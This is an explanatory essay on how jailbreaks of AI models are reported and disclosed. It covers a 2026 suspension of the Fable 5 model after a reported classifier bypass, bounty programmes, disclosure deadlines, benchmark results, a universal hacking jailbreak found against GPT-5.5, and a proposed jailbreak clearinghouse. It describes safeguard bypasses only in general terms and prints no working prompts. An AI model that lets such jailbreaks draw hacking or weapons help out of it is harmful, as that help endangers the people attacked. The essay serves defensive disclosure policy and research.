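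Anthropic ran these comparisons itself and had a stake in the result. But anyone with the report could run the same test on the same public models, so Anthropic would have taken a risk by getting it wrong. On this evidence, the jailbreak gave attackers little that they couldn't already get elsewhere, though it did get past a safeguard. Anthropic says it deliberately set the classifiers to block some probably harmless requests, to leave a margin for error, and that the Amazon technique only got requests within that margin past the classifiers.

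Officials and Anthropic could therefore both describe the same finding accurately and disagree about what to do. Officials saw a flaw in a powerful model's safeguards, while Anthropic examined what the jailbreak had produced and found routine defensive work. They had no agreed scale for the severity of a jailbreak, and Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

### How the suspension ended

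The White House presented the suspension as temporary. Its AI adviser, David Sacks, wrote that the administration hoped that Anthropic would fix the problem and that Fable 5 would return to general release as soon as possible. On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations. Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards, remained unavailable.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The company says researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models, examined the old and new safeguards and considered both extremely strong. The new classifier also interrupts harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

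On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that the models no longer needed an export licence. According to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic had promised in return to seek out and fix security problems, contribute to standards for later models, and tell officials about malicious use. Anthropic's own list of commitments is longer and includes giving officials early access to important new models and telling them promptly about significant jailbreaks. The company said some of these commitments continued work it was already doing.

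Access to Fable 5 began to return on 1 July, nearly three weeks after the shutdown.

### What the directive restricted

The government used an export law to restrict Fable 5, not the jailbreak. The directive placed no limits on Amazon's researchers or their report, and people who knew the technique could still describe it to others. But Fable 5 was a hosted model with a single owner, so the restriction made the technique useless against it because nobody could reach the model.

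Export rules for encryption had to control many separate copies of a program. Once PGP was on the internet, officials could investigate Philip Zimmermann but couldn't retrieve the code. In 2026, a single letter to one company cut off every Fable 5 user within hours. If Fable 5 had been an open-weight model, copies downloaded between Tuesday and Friday would have kept working.

Both rules were aimed at foreigners but also affected Americans. The encryption rules had left Americans with weaker products, and the Fable 5 directive took away their access to the model.

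The directive also avoided most of the speech questions raised by the encryption rules, because it restricted a service Anthropic was selling, whereas those rules had required Daniel Bernstein to get permission to publish. Anthropic could still have argued that the order was unlawful, but a court would probably have found it easier to uphold a limit on access to a product than a licence requirement for a research paper.

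Shutting down a hosted model is a powerful remedy for a serious jailbreak, but it is a disruptive way to deal with a minor one. A researcher who admires a model, or whose employer sells it, might also hesitate to report a small flaw if the government could respond by shutting the model down.

### Anthropic's open channel for hacking jailbreaks

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic opened a HackerOne programme for jailbreaks that make the model help with hacking. Anyone can submit one without signing an NDA. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, researchers can publish their findings once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and can report the same jailbreak to other affected companies. Anthropic pays nothing for these reports. It also said it was setting up a team to watch its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock.

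These terms are close to the ones Anthropic already applied to ordinary software flaws. They are much looser than its terms for jailbreaks involving chemical or biological weapons, as the reporting routes available in the second half of 2026 show.

| Developer and type of jailbreak | Route | Who can use it | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology | Private bounty | Accepted applicants who sign an NDA | $50,000 for a universal jailbreak |
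| Anthropic, chemical, biological and nuclear weapons | Private bounty | Accepted applicants who sign an NDA | Up to $25,000 in 2025 |
| Anthropic, hacking with Fable 5 | HackerOne programme | Anyone | None |
| Google, any | Feedback tools in its products | Any user | None |
| Meta, any | None in its bounty | Nobody | None |
| SpaceXAI, any | Safety team's email address | Anyone | None |

Barton-Cooper and Gleave think that Anthropic opened the hacking channel because of outside pressure, not because hacking jailbreaks are more serious. The timing supports their view, since the channel opened as the export controls ended. There may also be a practical reason to treat hacking and weapons jailbreaks differently, since security professionals can use a published account of a hacking jailbreak to protect their own systems, while few members of the public can do anything useful with a jailbreak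 for nerve agents. That would justify delaying or shortening what a researcher publishes about weapons, but not closing the reporting channel to people who haven't signed an NDA.

Anthropic has promised to tell government officials about significant jailbreaks, so a report sent only to the company through the hacking channel may still reach them, even if the researcher doesn't want to deal with the government.

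### FLARE-AI and reports to several companies

Someone whose jailbreak works on four companies' models would still have to report it through four different routes. FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that researchers at six American universities released in July 2026, instead sends a single report to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. CERT/CC is part of the Software Engineering Institute and has handled reports of software flaws since 1988. Its staff contact each affected company, help arrange a fix, and agree on an embargo before publication.

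This resembles the shared reporting system that Longpre and colleagues had asked for. No single company can suppress the report, because CERT/CC has a copy and doesn't work for any of them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse for jailbreaks and see FLARE-AI as a first step towards one. They describe the tool as an early-stage project that depends on AI companies choosing to cooperate. CERT/CC can pass a jailbreak to Google or Meta but can't make either company treat it as a flaw that needs fixing.

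### Transluce and the AEF-1 standard

Organisations that test models professionally find many flaws and need one rule for disclosing them. The AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent testers, AEF-1, requires them to publish a disclosure policy and follow it. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies and tests AI systems, adopted its policy on 27 August 2026.

Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* classifies universal jailbreaks, and safeguard failures that give real help with hacking or biological weapons, as security vulnerabilities if the developer can feasibly fix them. Transluce will generally tell the developer about these first and the public within 60 days. It may agree to wait longer if the developer is making an honest effort to fix the flaw. It may also warn other companies whose models could have the same flaw.

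Most other problems count as behavioural flaws, such as a chatbot that flatters its users or handles a mental health crisis badly. Transluce decides case by case whether to notify the developer about these. Keeping them private for two months may protect nobody, because criminals gain little from knowing about them and customers could use the information to choose a safer product.

The 60-day limit gives a developer a reason to act that the private bounties lack, because the developer can't prevent publication by doing nothing. However, Transluce may withhold details that would mainly help wrongdoers, especially for open-weight models that nobody can patch. It may also have to sign an NDA to get special access to a model, which brings back the problem the policy was meant to solve.

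Another exception puts pressure on developers. Transluce may give no advance notice to a company that lacks a reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbour, or that has a record of retaliating against researchers, so the company could learn about its flaw at the same time as everyone else. This threat is credible for behavioural flaws, but a company would lose less over a jailbreak that helps people make weapons, because Transluce would probably withhold the details anyway.

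### MLCommons' benchmark of October 2026

In February 2026, MLCommons said it would develop attack code that others could audit. It kept that code private when it published the first full version of its jailbreak benchmark in October. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) also withhold the exact prompts, reusable templates and detailed settings from *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*. They keep the evidence for authorised auditors and trusted researchers to examine, and they consulted companies and other interested groups before deciding what to publish.

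The benchmark tested eight open-weight models. About 11 percent of responses to ordinary prompts were unsafe, compared with about 19 percent under attack. Reporting the attacks to the developers could not protect people using copies they had already downloaded, so withholding the attack prompts was one of the few precautions left.

The precaution was probably modest, because MLCommons took its attacks from published papers, practitioners' reports and community submissions. A skilled attacker could look up the same sources, though the benchmark would have saved them the work of choosing, programming and testing the attacks. A less skilled attacker couldn't do that work at all.

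### State AI laws and researchers

Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) examined ten bills on advanced AI models in seven American states. Four had become law by August 2026, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. The bills mostly require large developers to publish safety plans, assess catastrophic risks and report incidents. They create no new offences for researchers, but they also provide no safe harbour for good-faith security research done with the help of an AI model. Such a safe harbour could have protected researchers without depending on a company's goodwill.

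Disclose.io was mainly concerned with people who use a model to test another system, such as a bank's network, with the bank's permission. Because the bills don't regulate researchers, the risk to people who jailbreak the model itself still comes mostly from the developer's terms and from older laws on computer intrusion.

The bills could still affect both groups indirectly, because a developer with a legal duty to reduce the risk of cyberattacks has one more reason to refuse any request that looks like hacking, even from someone with permission. Disclose.io presents this as an inference and notes that the catastrophes the bills describe are far larger than anything a normal security test could cause. The California law and those modelled on it apply to incidents with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The inference is still plausible, because Anthropic,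 under pressure from the federal government, had already given Fable 5 a classifier that blocks harmless programming requests more often.

Connecticut's law comes closest to protecting authorised testing because it defines a cyberattack as access without permission or beyond the permission given, which excludes tests that a system's owner has approved. A developer's model can still refuse to help with these tests.

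## What reporting jailbreaks before publication can achieve

A researcher who reports a jailbreak before publishing it gives the developer time to fix the model while few people know how to get past its safeguards. Software companies have dealt with security flaws this way for decades, and economists have measured some of the effects. The practice suits hosted models fairly well, because one company can change the model for every user. How much it achieves depends on how fast the developer fixes the model and how soon somebody else would have found the same jailbreak.

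### Deadlines for software flaws

CERT/CC, which has coordinated fixes for software flaws since 1988, finishes by publishing an advisory that links to the patch and explains how users can protect themselves. Researchers who lost patience with a company could instead post the full details of a flaw, sometimes with working attack code, to a public mailing list such as Bugtraq. They argued that companies hurried only when the public was watching. Critics replied that this left users with no defence until the patch arrived.

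A fixed deadline is a compromise in which the researcher reports the flaw privately and publishes it after a set number of days, whether or not the company has finished its patch. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, made 90 days the best-known deadline. Ninety days is still the usual private period, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic: Claude Mythos identified 10,000+ software flaws*.

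### Effects of publication on attacks and patches

In *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) measured how attackers respond to the publication of security flaws. They used 14 honeypots, decoy computers with no real users, so nearly all traffic reaching them is hostile. They picked 328 flaws at random from a public database and counted attacks on each during nine periods of five to seven days between November 2002 and December 2003. Most of the flaws were already public and had a patch. Others had no patch, and a few dozen were still secret when the counting began.

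In a honeypot study of 328 flaws, publication increased attacks by about 0.74 per computer per day compared with flaws that stayed secret. A patch for an already public flaw reduced attacks by about 0.48 per day. Both estimates are rough, because only 44 of the flaws drew any attacks and, under another of the study's methods, patches appeared to increase attacks on average. Honeypots also miss attackers who choose a particular victim.

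The researchers found that a patch can help attackers too. When a company published a flaw and its patch together, the first attack came after 16 days on average, compared with 40 days when there was no patch. A patch shows which part of a program was wrong, and attackers can use that knowledge against anyone who hasn't installed the patch.

*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, a later study, compared flaws that researchers disclosed in full with flaws they disclosed in a more limited way. According to its abstract, full disclosure led to earlier attacks and spread them to more targets, but did not change the total number. The effect was larger when researchers were reporting many flaws at once, which suggests that attackers take advantage of overworked defenders. This evidence suggests that delaying full disclosure mostly gives defenders more time,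 which helps only if they use it.

There is less agreement on whether publicity makes companies patch faster. In an earlier version of *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), Arora, Krishnan and colleagues concluded that early disclosure leads companies to release patches sooner, and that companies respond faster still when the disclosure comes from CERT/CC.

The Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), a blogger's reanalysis of their data, gives less clear evidence. In the raw figures, companies took longer to patch public flaws, perhaps because researchers report the most dangerous ones privately and companies fix those first. After adjusting for severity, the blogger estimated that patches took about 35 percent longer when the company alone knew of the flaw, but only 13 percent longer for severe flaws.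 The model fitted the data poorly, and its printed results seem to show the opposite, since a positive coefficient in this type of model normally means that the patch came sooner. Publicity probably hurries some companies, but the evidence is weakest for severe flaws, which matter most.

### The PHP leak of October 2026

In October 2026 the maintainers of PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web, were preparing fixes for two critical flaws. Everyone who knew about the flaws was supposed to keep them secret until 22 October. *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (Daubois, 2026) describes how information leaked in several places on the same day, despite this embargo. On 20 October an anonymous post appeared on Hacker News and soon came down, but screenshots had already spread. A picture of an attack tool also leaked, and then the security company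 watchTowr publicly confirmed that the flaws were real. PHP's maintainers released the fixes a day early.

The software supplier Chainguard shipped the fixes to its customers before the embargo ended. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said reports of attacks justified this. Barnes (2026) argues in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* that those reports don't hold up and that Chainguard made the wrong decision. Any participant in an embargo can make the same choice and end it for the others.

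The leak also hurt defenders by spreading unreliable information. Daubois says the rumours were right about how serious the flaws were but wrong about most of the details, and that they left out the temporary measure that would really have helped. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes operators spending the day of the release working out whether they ran PHP and where to get the fix.

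Somebody may have known about the flaws before the leak. Amazon recorded an attempted attack on 17 October, four days before the fixes came out. Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that mass activity began soon after the release.

The PHP Foundation, which funds work on the language, had already found one of the two flaws in 2024. According to *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026), the people involved stalled for months because they could not agree on a fix. Leaving a flaw unfixed for two years is much riskier once anyone can ask an AI model to search the same code.

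### Anthropic's 30-day deadline

AI models are getting better at hacking. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks they could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Two models released after the February estimate did better than either trend predicted.

Anthropic, whose models have found thousands of flaws in other people's software, is shortening its deadlines. For flaws it reports from 1 January 2027, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets these targets for sharing details publicly:

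| Type of flaw | Deadline | Possible extension |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers are already using it | 7 days | 7 days |
| Critical or high severity | 30 days | 14 days |
| All others | 45 days | 14 days |

Until then the deadline is 90 days. If a patch comes out first, Anthropic will usually wait another 30 days before publishing full technical details, to give users time to install the patch. If the software's maintainers do not reply within 15 days, Anthropic will try to bring in an outside coordinator and will publish when the deadline passes.

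Maintainers may struggle to keep up with these reports. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of them, about 12 percent. Many of the reports were recent, so the share will rise, but volunteers can't patch software as fast as a model can find flaws in it. Anthropic promises to agree on a manageable pace with each project. It has been slow to publish its findings. In June the security company VulnCheck pointed out that ten of them had passed the 90-day deadline without Anthropic revealing them.

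The policy covers flaws that Anthropic reports to others. When outsiders report jailbreaks through its private bounty, it accepts no deadline at all.

### Fixing a jailbreak and patching software

A hosted model has two advantages over ordinary software. Its developer installs the fix, so attackers can't target users who are slow to update. Attackers also can't download the patch and study it, although they can test the model to see what has changed. The 16-day finding from the honeypots therefore has no close equivalent for hosted models, and a developer that fixes a jailbreak protects its model from hobbyists, criminals and foreign states on the same day.

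However, the fix is rarely complete. A programmer can often remove a software flaw for good by correcting a faulty line of code. Developers instead show a model examples of requests to refuse, and it has to estimate which other requests to refuse. CNAS explains that better examples make this estimate more accurate, but that no model generalises perfectly, so it will always misclassify some requests.

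Developers can block a wider range of requests as a precaution, but this also blocks some legitimate requests from ordinary users. Anthropic did this with the classifier that ended the Fable 5 suspension. Software patches sometimes break legitimate functions too, but rarely on purpose.

### Two tests of safeguards in 2026

In January 2026 Anthropic published *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026), which describes a new version of the classifiers that check Claude's conversations for dangerous content. Testers recruited with HackerOne's help and several outside organisations attacked versions of the system. CNAS reports that they found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, though they did find narrower ones.

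Three months later, AISI attacked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and developed a universal jailbreak within six hours. It worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI supplied for the test, including tasks where the model acts as an agent over many steps, according to The Decoder, a technology news site.

The two results are compatible. Different companies built the safeguards, and Anthropic's classifiers were designed mainly to stop help with weapons, while AISI was testing protection against hacking. The domain makes a large difference. Davies (2025), an AISI researcher, said in *State of Jailbreaks* that getting help with biological misuse took about five hours, compared with ten minutes for some other kinds of harmful content. In February, after Anthropic's test, AISI had also developed a more powerful way to search for jailbreaks. Anthropic's 1,700 hours of testing show that a good defence can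 hold against the attacks that exist at the time, but nobody can guarantee that it will hold against later ones.

After AISI's report, OpenAI updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from verifying how well the final version worked. Even this nearly ideal report, from expert government testers to a developer that wanted their help, ended without outside confirmation of a fix.

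The same thing seems to have happened with the next model. According to OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6, cited in the security company Penligent's blog post *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing before launch, some of them within hours. OpenAI said it had dealt with the specific attacks reported. In July, FAR.AI's toolkit found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, but by early August Barton-Cooper and Gleave could cite a new one that had made the model help with cyberattacks. OpenAI's fixes had probably made the model harder to break, since a standard set of public techniques no longer worked, but skilled people could still break it.

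### How long a fix takes

Google says that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work, while Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that a few examples can be enough. They disagree partly over what counts as a fix. Anthropic blocked one reported technique on Fable 5 in less than three weeks, so a developer can act on a single report in reasonable time. Building safeguards that resist techniques nobody has reported yet takes much longer. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* attributes the strongest safeguards FAR.AI tested to more than a year of steady investment, which is fairly close to Google's position.

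But FAR.AI also found that every weakness in its tests belonged to a known class, and that another company's product already had a defence against it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was one of the two models that were jailbroken for under $300. The long-term effort that safeguards require is a good reason to expect them to be imperfect, but it does not explain why a company would leave known weaknesses open. Davies says that a model's general ability was a poor guide to how well it resisted jailbreaks, and that improvements came from investment in engineering. The time needed to jailbreak some models had risen from ten minutes to seven hours in six months.

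Gleave runs FAR.AI, so the reply to Google and the test results are not independent. The tests still support the narrower claim because other companies had already deployed the defences in question.

### Limits of a private report

A private report is less useful when the model has many other jailbreaks. FAR.AI found hundreds across the two weakest models it tested, so a developer that fixed one and did nothing else would barely slow an attacker. In 2004, the security researcher Eric Rescorla made a similar argument about software, that finding and disclosing individual flaws did not improve programs enough to justify the effort because so many remained. The argument is weaker for a well-defended model, where universal jailbreaks are rare and hard to find, and for a developer that uses each report to block a whole class of jailbreaks.

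If a jailbreak combines public techniques, as some in FAR.AI's tests did, keeping the combination private hides very little from attackers. Reporting it is still worthwhile because the developer learns which public techniques to defend against.

Attackers can also switch models. If Anthropic fixes a jailbreak on Claude and the same request works on Grok, the attacker loses only whatever Claude could do better. When every leading model can answer a question, protection is only as strong as the weakest safeguards among them. A report to one company therefore achieves most when that company's model has abilities that others lack, or when the company can pass the warning on to other developers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has arranged for its members to share such information, but outsiders can't see how much they share.

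Davies reported that open-weight models were about 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed ones. Telling their developers about a jailbreak before publication also achieves less. They can use the report to improve the next version, but nobody can fix the copies that people already have, so an embargo has no natural end. A researcher can only weigh the value of publishing against a risk that fades slowly as people move to newer models.

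### The chance that someone else finds it first

During an embargo, another person may find the same jailbreak. A simple calculation shows how much the developer's speed matters.

Suppose that others find it at an average rate of *r* per day and that the developer takes *F* days to fix it. If the rate stays constant and the finders work independently, the chance that nobody finds it in time is e^(−*rF*), where e is about 2.718. The chance that somebody finds it first is therefore:

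1 − e^(−*rF*)

If *r* is 1/60, there is one rediscovery every 60 days on average. For a fix that takes 14 days, *rF* is 14/60, or about 0.23, and the chance of a rediscovery in that time is about 21 percent. For a fix that takes 90 days, *rF* is 1.5 and the chance is about 78 percent.

| Average time between rediscoveries | 14-day fix | 30-day fix | 90-day fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 75% | 95% | over 99% |
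| 60 days | 21% | 39% | 78% |
| 600 days | 2% | 5% | 14% |

These rates are illustrative. There seems to be no published estimate of how often people rediscover jailbreaks, and the true rate must vary widely. A jailbreak built from public parts might belong in the top row, while one that specialists needed a new method to find might belong in the bottom row, at least until they publish the method.

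Many people who rediscover a jailbreak will not misuse it or post it online. If only one in ten would, a jailbreak that someone finds every 60 days on average would be found by such a person every 600 days. The chance of that happening during a 90-day fix is about 14 percent, compared with a 78 percent chance that anyone finds it.

The constant rate is the least realistic assumption. Interest in a model jumps when it comes out, and a new paper can lead many people to look for the same kind of jailbreak. AI agents that search for jailbreaks would raise the rate for everyone. The calculation also starts on the day of the report, when a criminal may already have been using the jailbreak for a month.

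Even a 78 percent chance of rediscovery is a reason for the developer to fix the jailbreak faster rather than for the researcher to publish at once, since publication would give the jailbreak to everybody on the first day. Cutting the time to a fix from 90 days to 14 removes nearly three quarters of the risk in the middle row, more than any wording in a licence or notice could. For a researcher who has waited three months without a reply, the same figure is a reason to warn other affected companies and the government, because someone else may already have found the jailbreak.

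### Deciding what to withhold

Two scales could help researchers and developers judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic's scale, which it has published as the Cyber Jailbreak Severity framework, covers only jailbreaks that help with hacking. CNAS proposes four measures for any kind of harm:

- **Universality** is the range of requests for which the jailbreak works, from a single prompt to several unrelated domains.
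- **Depth** is how long it keeps working, from one reply to a long task that the model carries out as an agent.
- **Unlocks** means how dangerous the resulting help is, compared with what people can already get elsewhere.
- **Diffusion** is the number of people who can obtain or reproduce it.

On these measures, AISI's GPT-5.5 jailbreak scored high for universality within hacking and for depth, but low for diffusion as long as only AISI and OpenAI knew how it worked. The unlocks measure would have been the most useful in the Fable 5 dispute, where Anthropic and the government disagreed over how much the technique helped an attacker. CNAS does not say how to weigh the four measures against each other, so officials acting in good faith could still reach different conclusions.

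CNAS proposes tailoring the government's response to the result. Officials could ask for a fix to that jailbreak, broader changes to the safeguards, or identity checks on users. They could cut off public access only in the worst cases. They could also help likely victims strengthen their systems, which would help protect them even if attackers switched to another model.

Both scales measure how urgently a developer should act, so researchers should be careful using them to decide what to publish. A jailbreak that is already widespread gets the highest mark for diffusion even though withholding it achieves almost nothing, while an obscure one gets a low mark because nobody has published it. The researcher should score the jailbreak twice, once as it is now and once as if the material were public, and look at the difference.

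That difference varies across parts of the work. If a model gave instructions for making a nerve agent, those instructions remain dangerous after the developer fixes the jailbreak, so there is seldom a reason to publish them. A working prompt loses most of its value to attackers once every affected hosted model has a fix, but it may work on an open-weight model for years. A general account of the technique helps other developers, though during an embargo it may be enough for an AI agent to rebuild the code. Reporting only that a model had a universal jailbreak and how many days its developer took to respond gives attackers almost no help.

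Barton-Cooper and Gleave similarly would let a non-disclosure agreement cover full prompts and harmful answers, but would allow researchers to describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable delay. They would also let researchers tell governments and other affected developers. This seems right for most jailbreaks, but some techniques are so simple that a general description gives them away. For those, a researcher may have to publish only the result.

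### A clearinghouse for jailbreaks

Developers currently grade reports about their own products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that even FAR.AI, which has contacts at most of the companies, finds that they dispute its severity ratings and set their own timetables. The two propose an independent clearinghouse that would:

- accept reports all year from users and researchers, after checking who they are;
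- grade each jailbreak on a common scale, with outside specialists to judge the dangerous answers;
- tell all affected developers and relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo;
- help the researcher publish afterwards, pay a bounty from the developers' money, and release figures on how often each model fails and how long fixes take.

The bounty is meant to compete with less responsible buyers. Anthropic has warned that without legitimate, well-paid ways to report a jailbreak, some people may sell it on the black market. Anger can also keep researchers from reporting flaws privately. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention an independent researcher who recently published six flaws in Microsoft's products, and see the case as a warning to companies that make legal threats or break promises made in good faith.

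Somebody has to check every report, and Anthropic's search for software flaws shows how much work that can be. Its models had found 37,966 possible flaws by November 2026, but six outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of them. Anthropic says human review limits the pace. About 94 percent of the reviewed flaws were real, so the delay does not come mainly from false reports.

A clearinghouse would start with far fewer reports, but anyone with a toolkit like FAR.AI's could send it hundreds in a week. It could keep costs down by automatically running each jailbreak against the models and grouping jailbreaks that the same defence would stop. The main expense would be paying chemists and biologists to judge whether an answer was really dangerous, and few people are qualified to do this. Neither Barton-Cooper and Gleave nor CNAS estimates a budget.

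**Secrecy.** A collection of working jailbreaks for every leading model would be an obvious target for spies and criminals. Sharing a report with more people also makes a leak more likely. If each recipient independently had a 5 percent chance of leaking it (another invented figure), the chance of at least one leak would be about 23 percent with five recipients and about 40 percent with ten.

The PHP embargo shows that this worry is realistic, but PHP was a harder case because a great many companies ship or run their own copies of it, while only a handful of developers host leading AI models. The clearinghouse could also send full prompts only to companies whose models had failed its tests, and delete the prompts once the fixes worked. It would still hold more secrets than any single company does now, and would not be worth having if it could not protect them.

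AI developers would pay the bounties and help write the grading scale, so they could press the clearinghouse to grade their failures leniently or keep extending embargoes, and could threaten to leave if they disliked their results. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's plan would partly address this by publishing figures on severity and repair times, which would make unusual leniency easier to spot. A default deadline would help more, because developers would gain little by stalling if the clearinghouse had to publish at least the existence of a jailbreak after, say, 60 days.

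Public funding is the other obvious protection. CERT/CC belongs to a research centre that the US government funds, so software companies can't cut off its money. Government funding brings its own pressures, however. CNAS would go further by giving the work to CAISI and the NSA, which would receive reports, reproduce each jailbreak, test it on other companies' models and authorise public disclosure.

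These agencies could get a company's attention in a way that CERT/CC cannot. But researchers outside the United States might not want to send their best work to an American intelligence agency. It is also unclear whether "authorise" means that researchers would need permission to publish. If they did, the scheme would look much like the licensing rules that Daniel Bernstein challenged. If they could ignore the agency's decision, it would resemble the NSA's voluntary review of encryption papers, which authors used while the field was small and the NSA asked for little.
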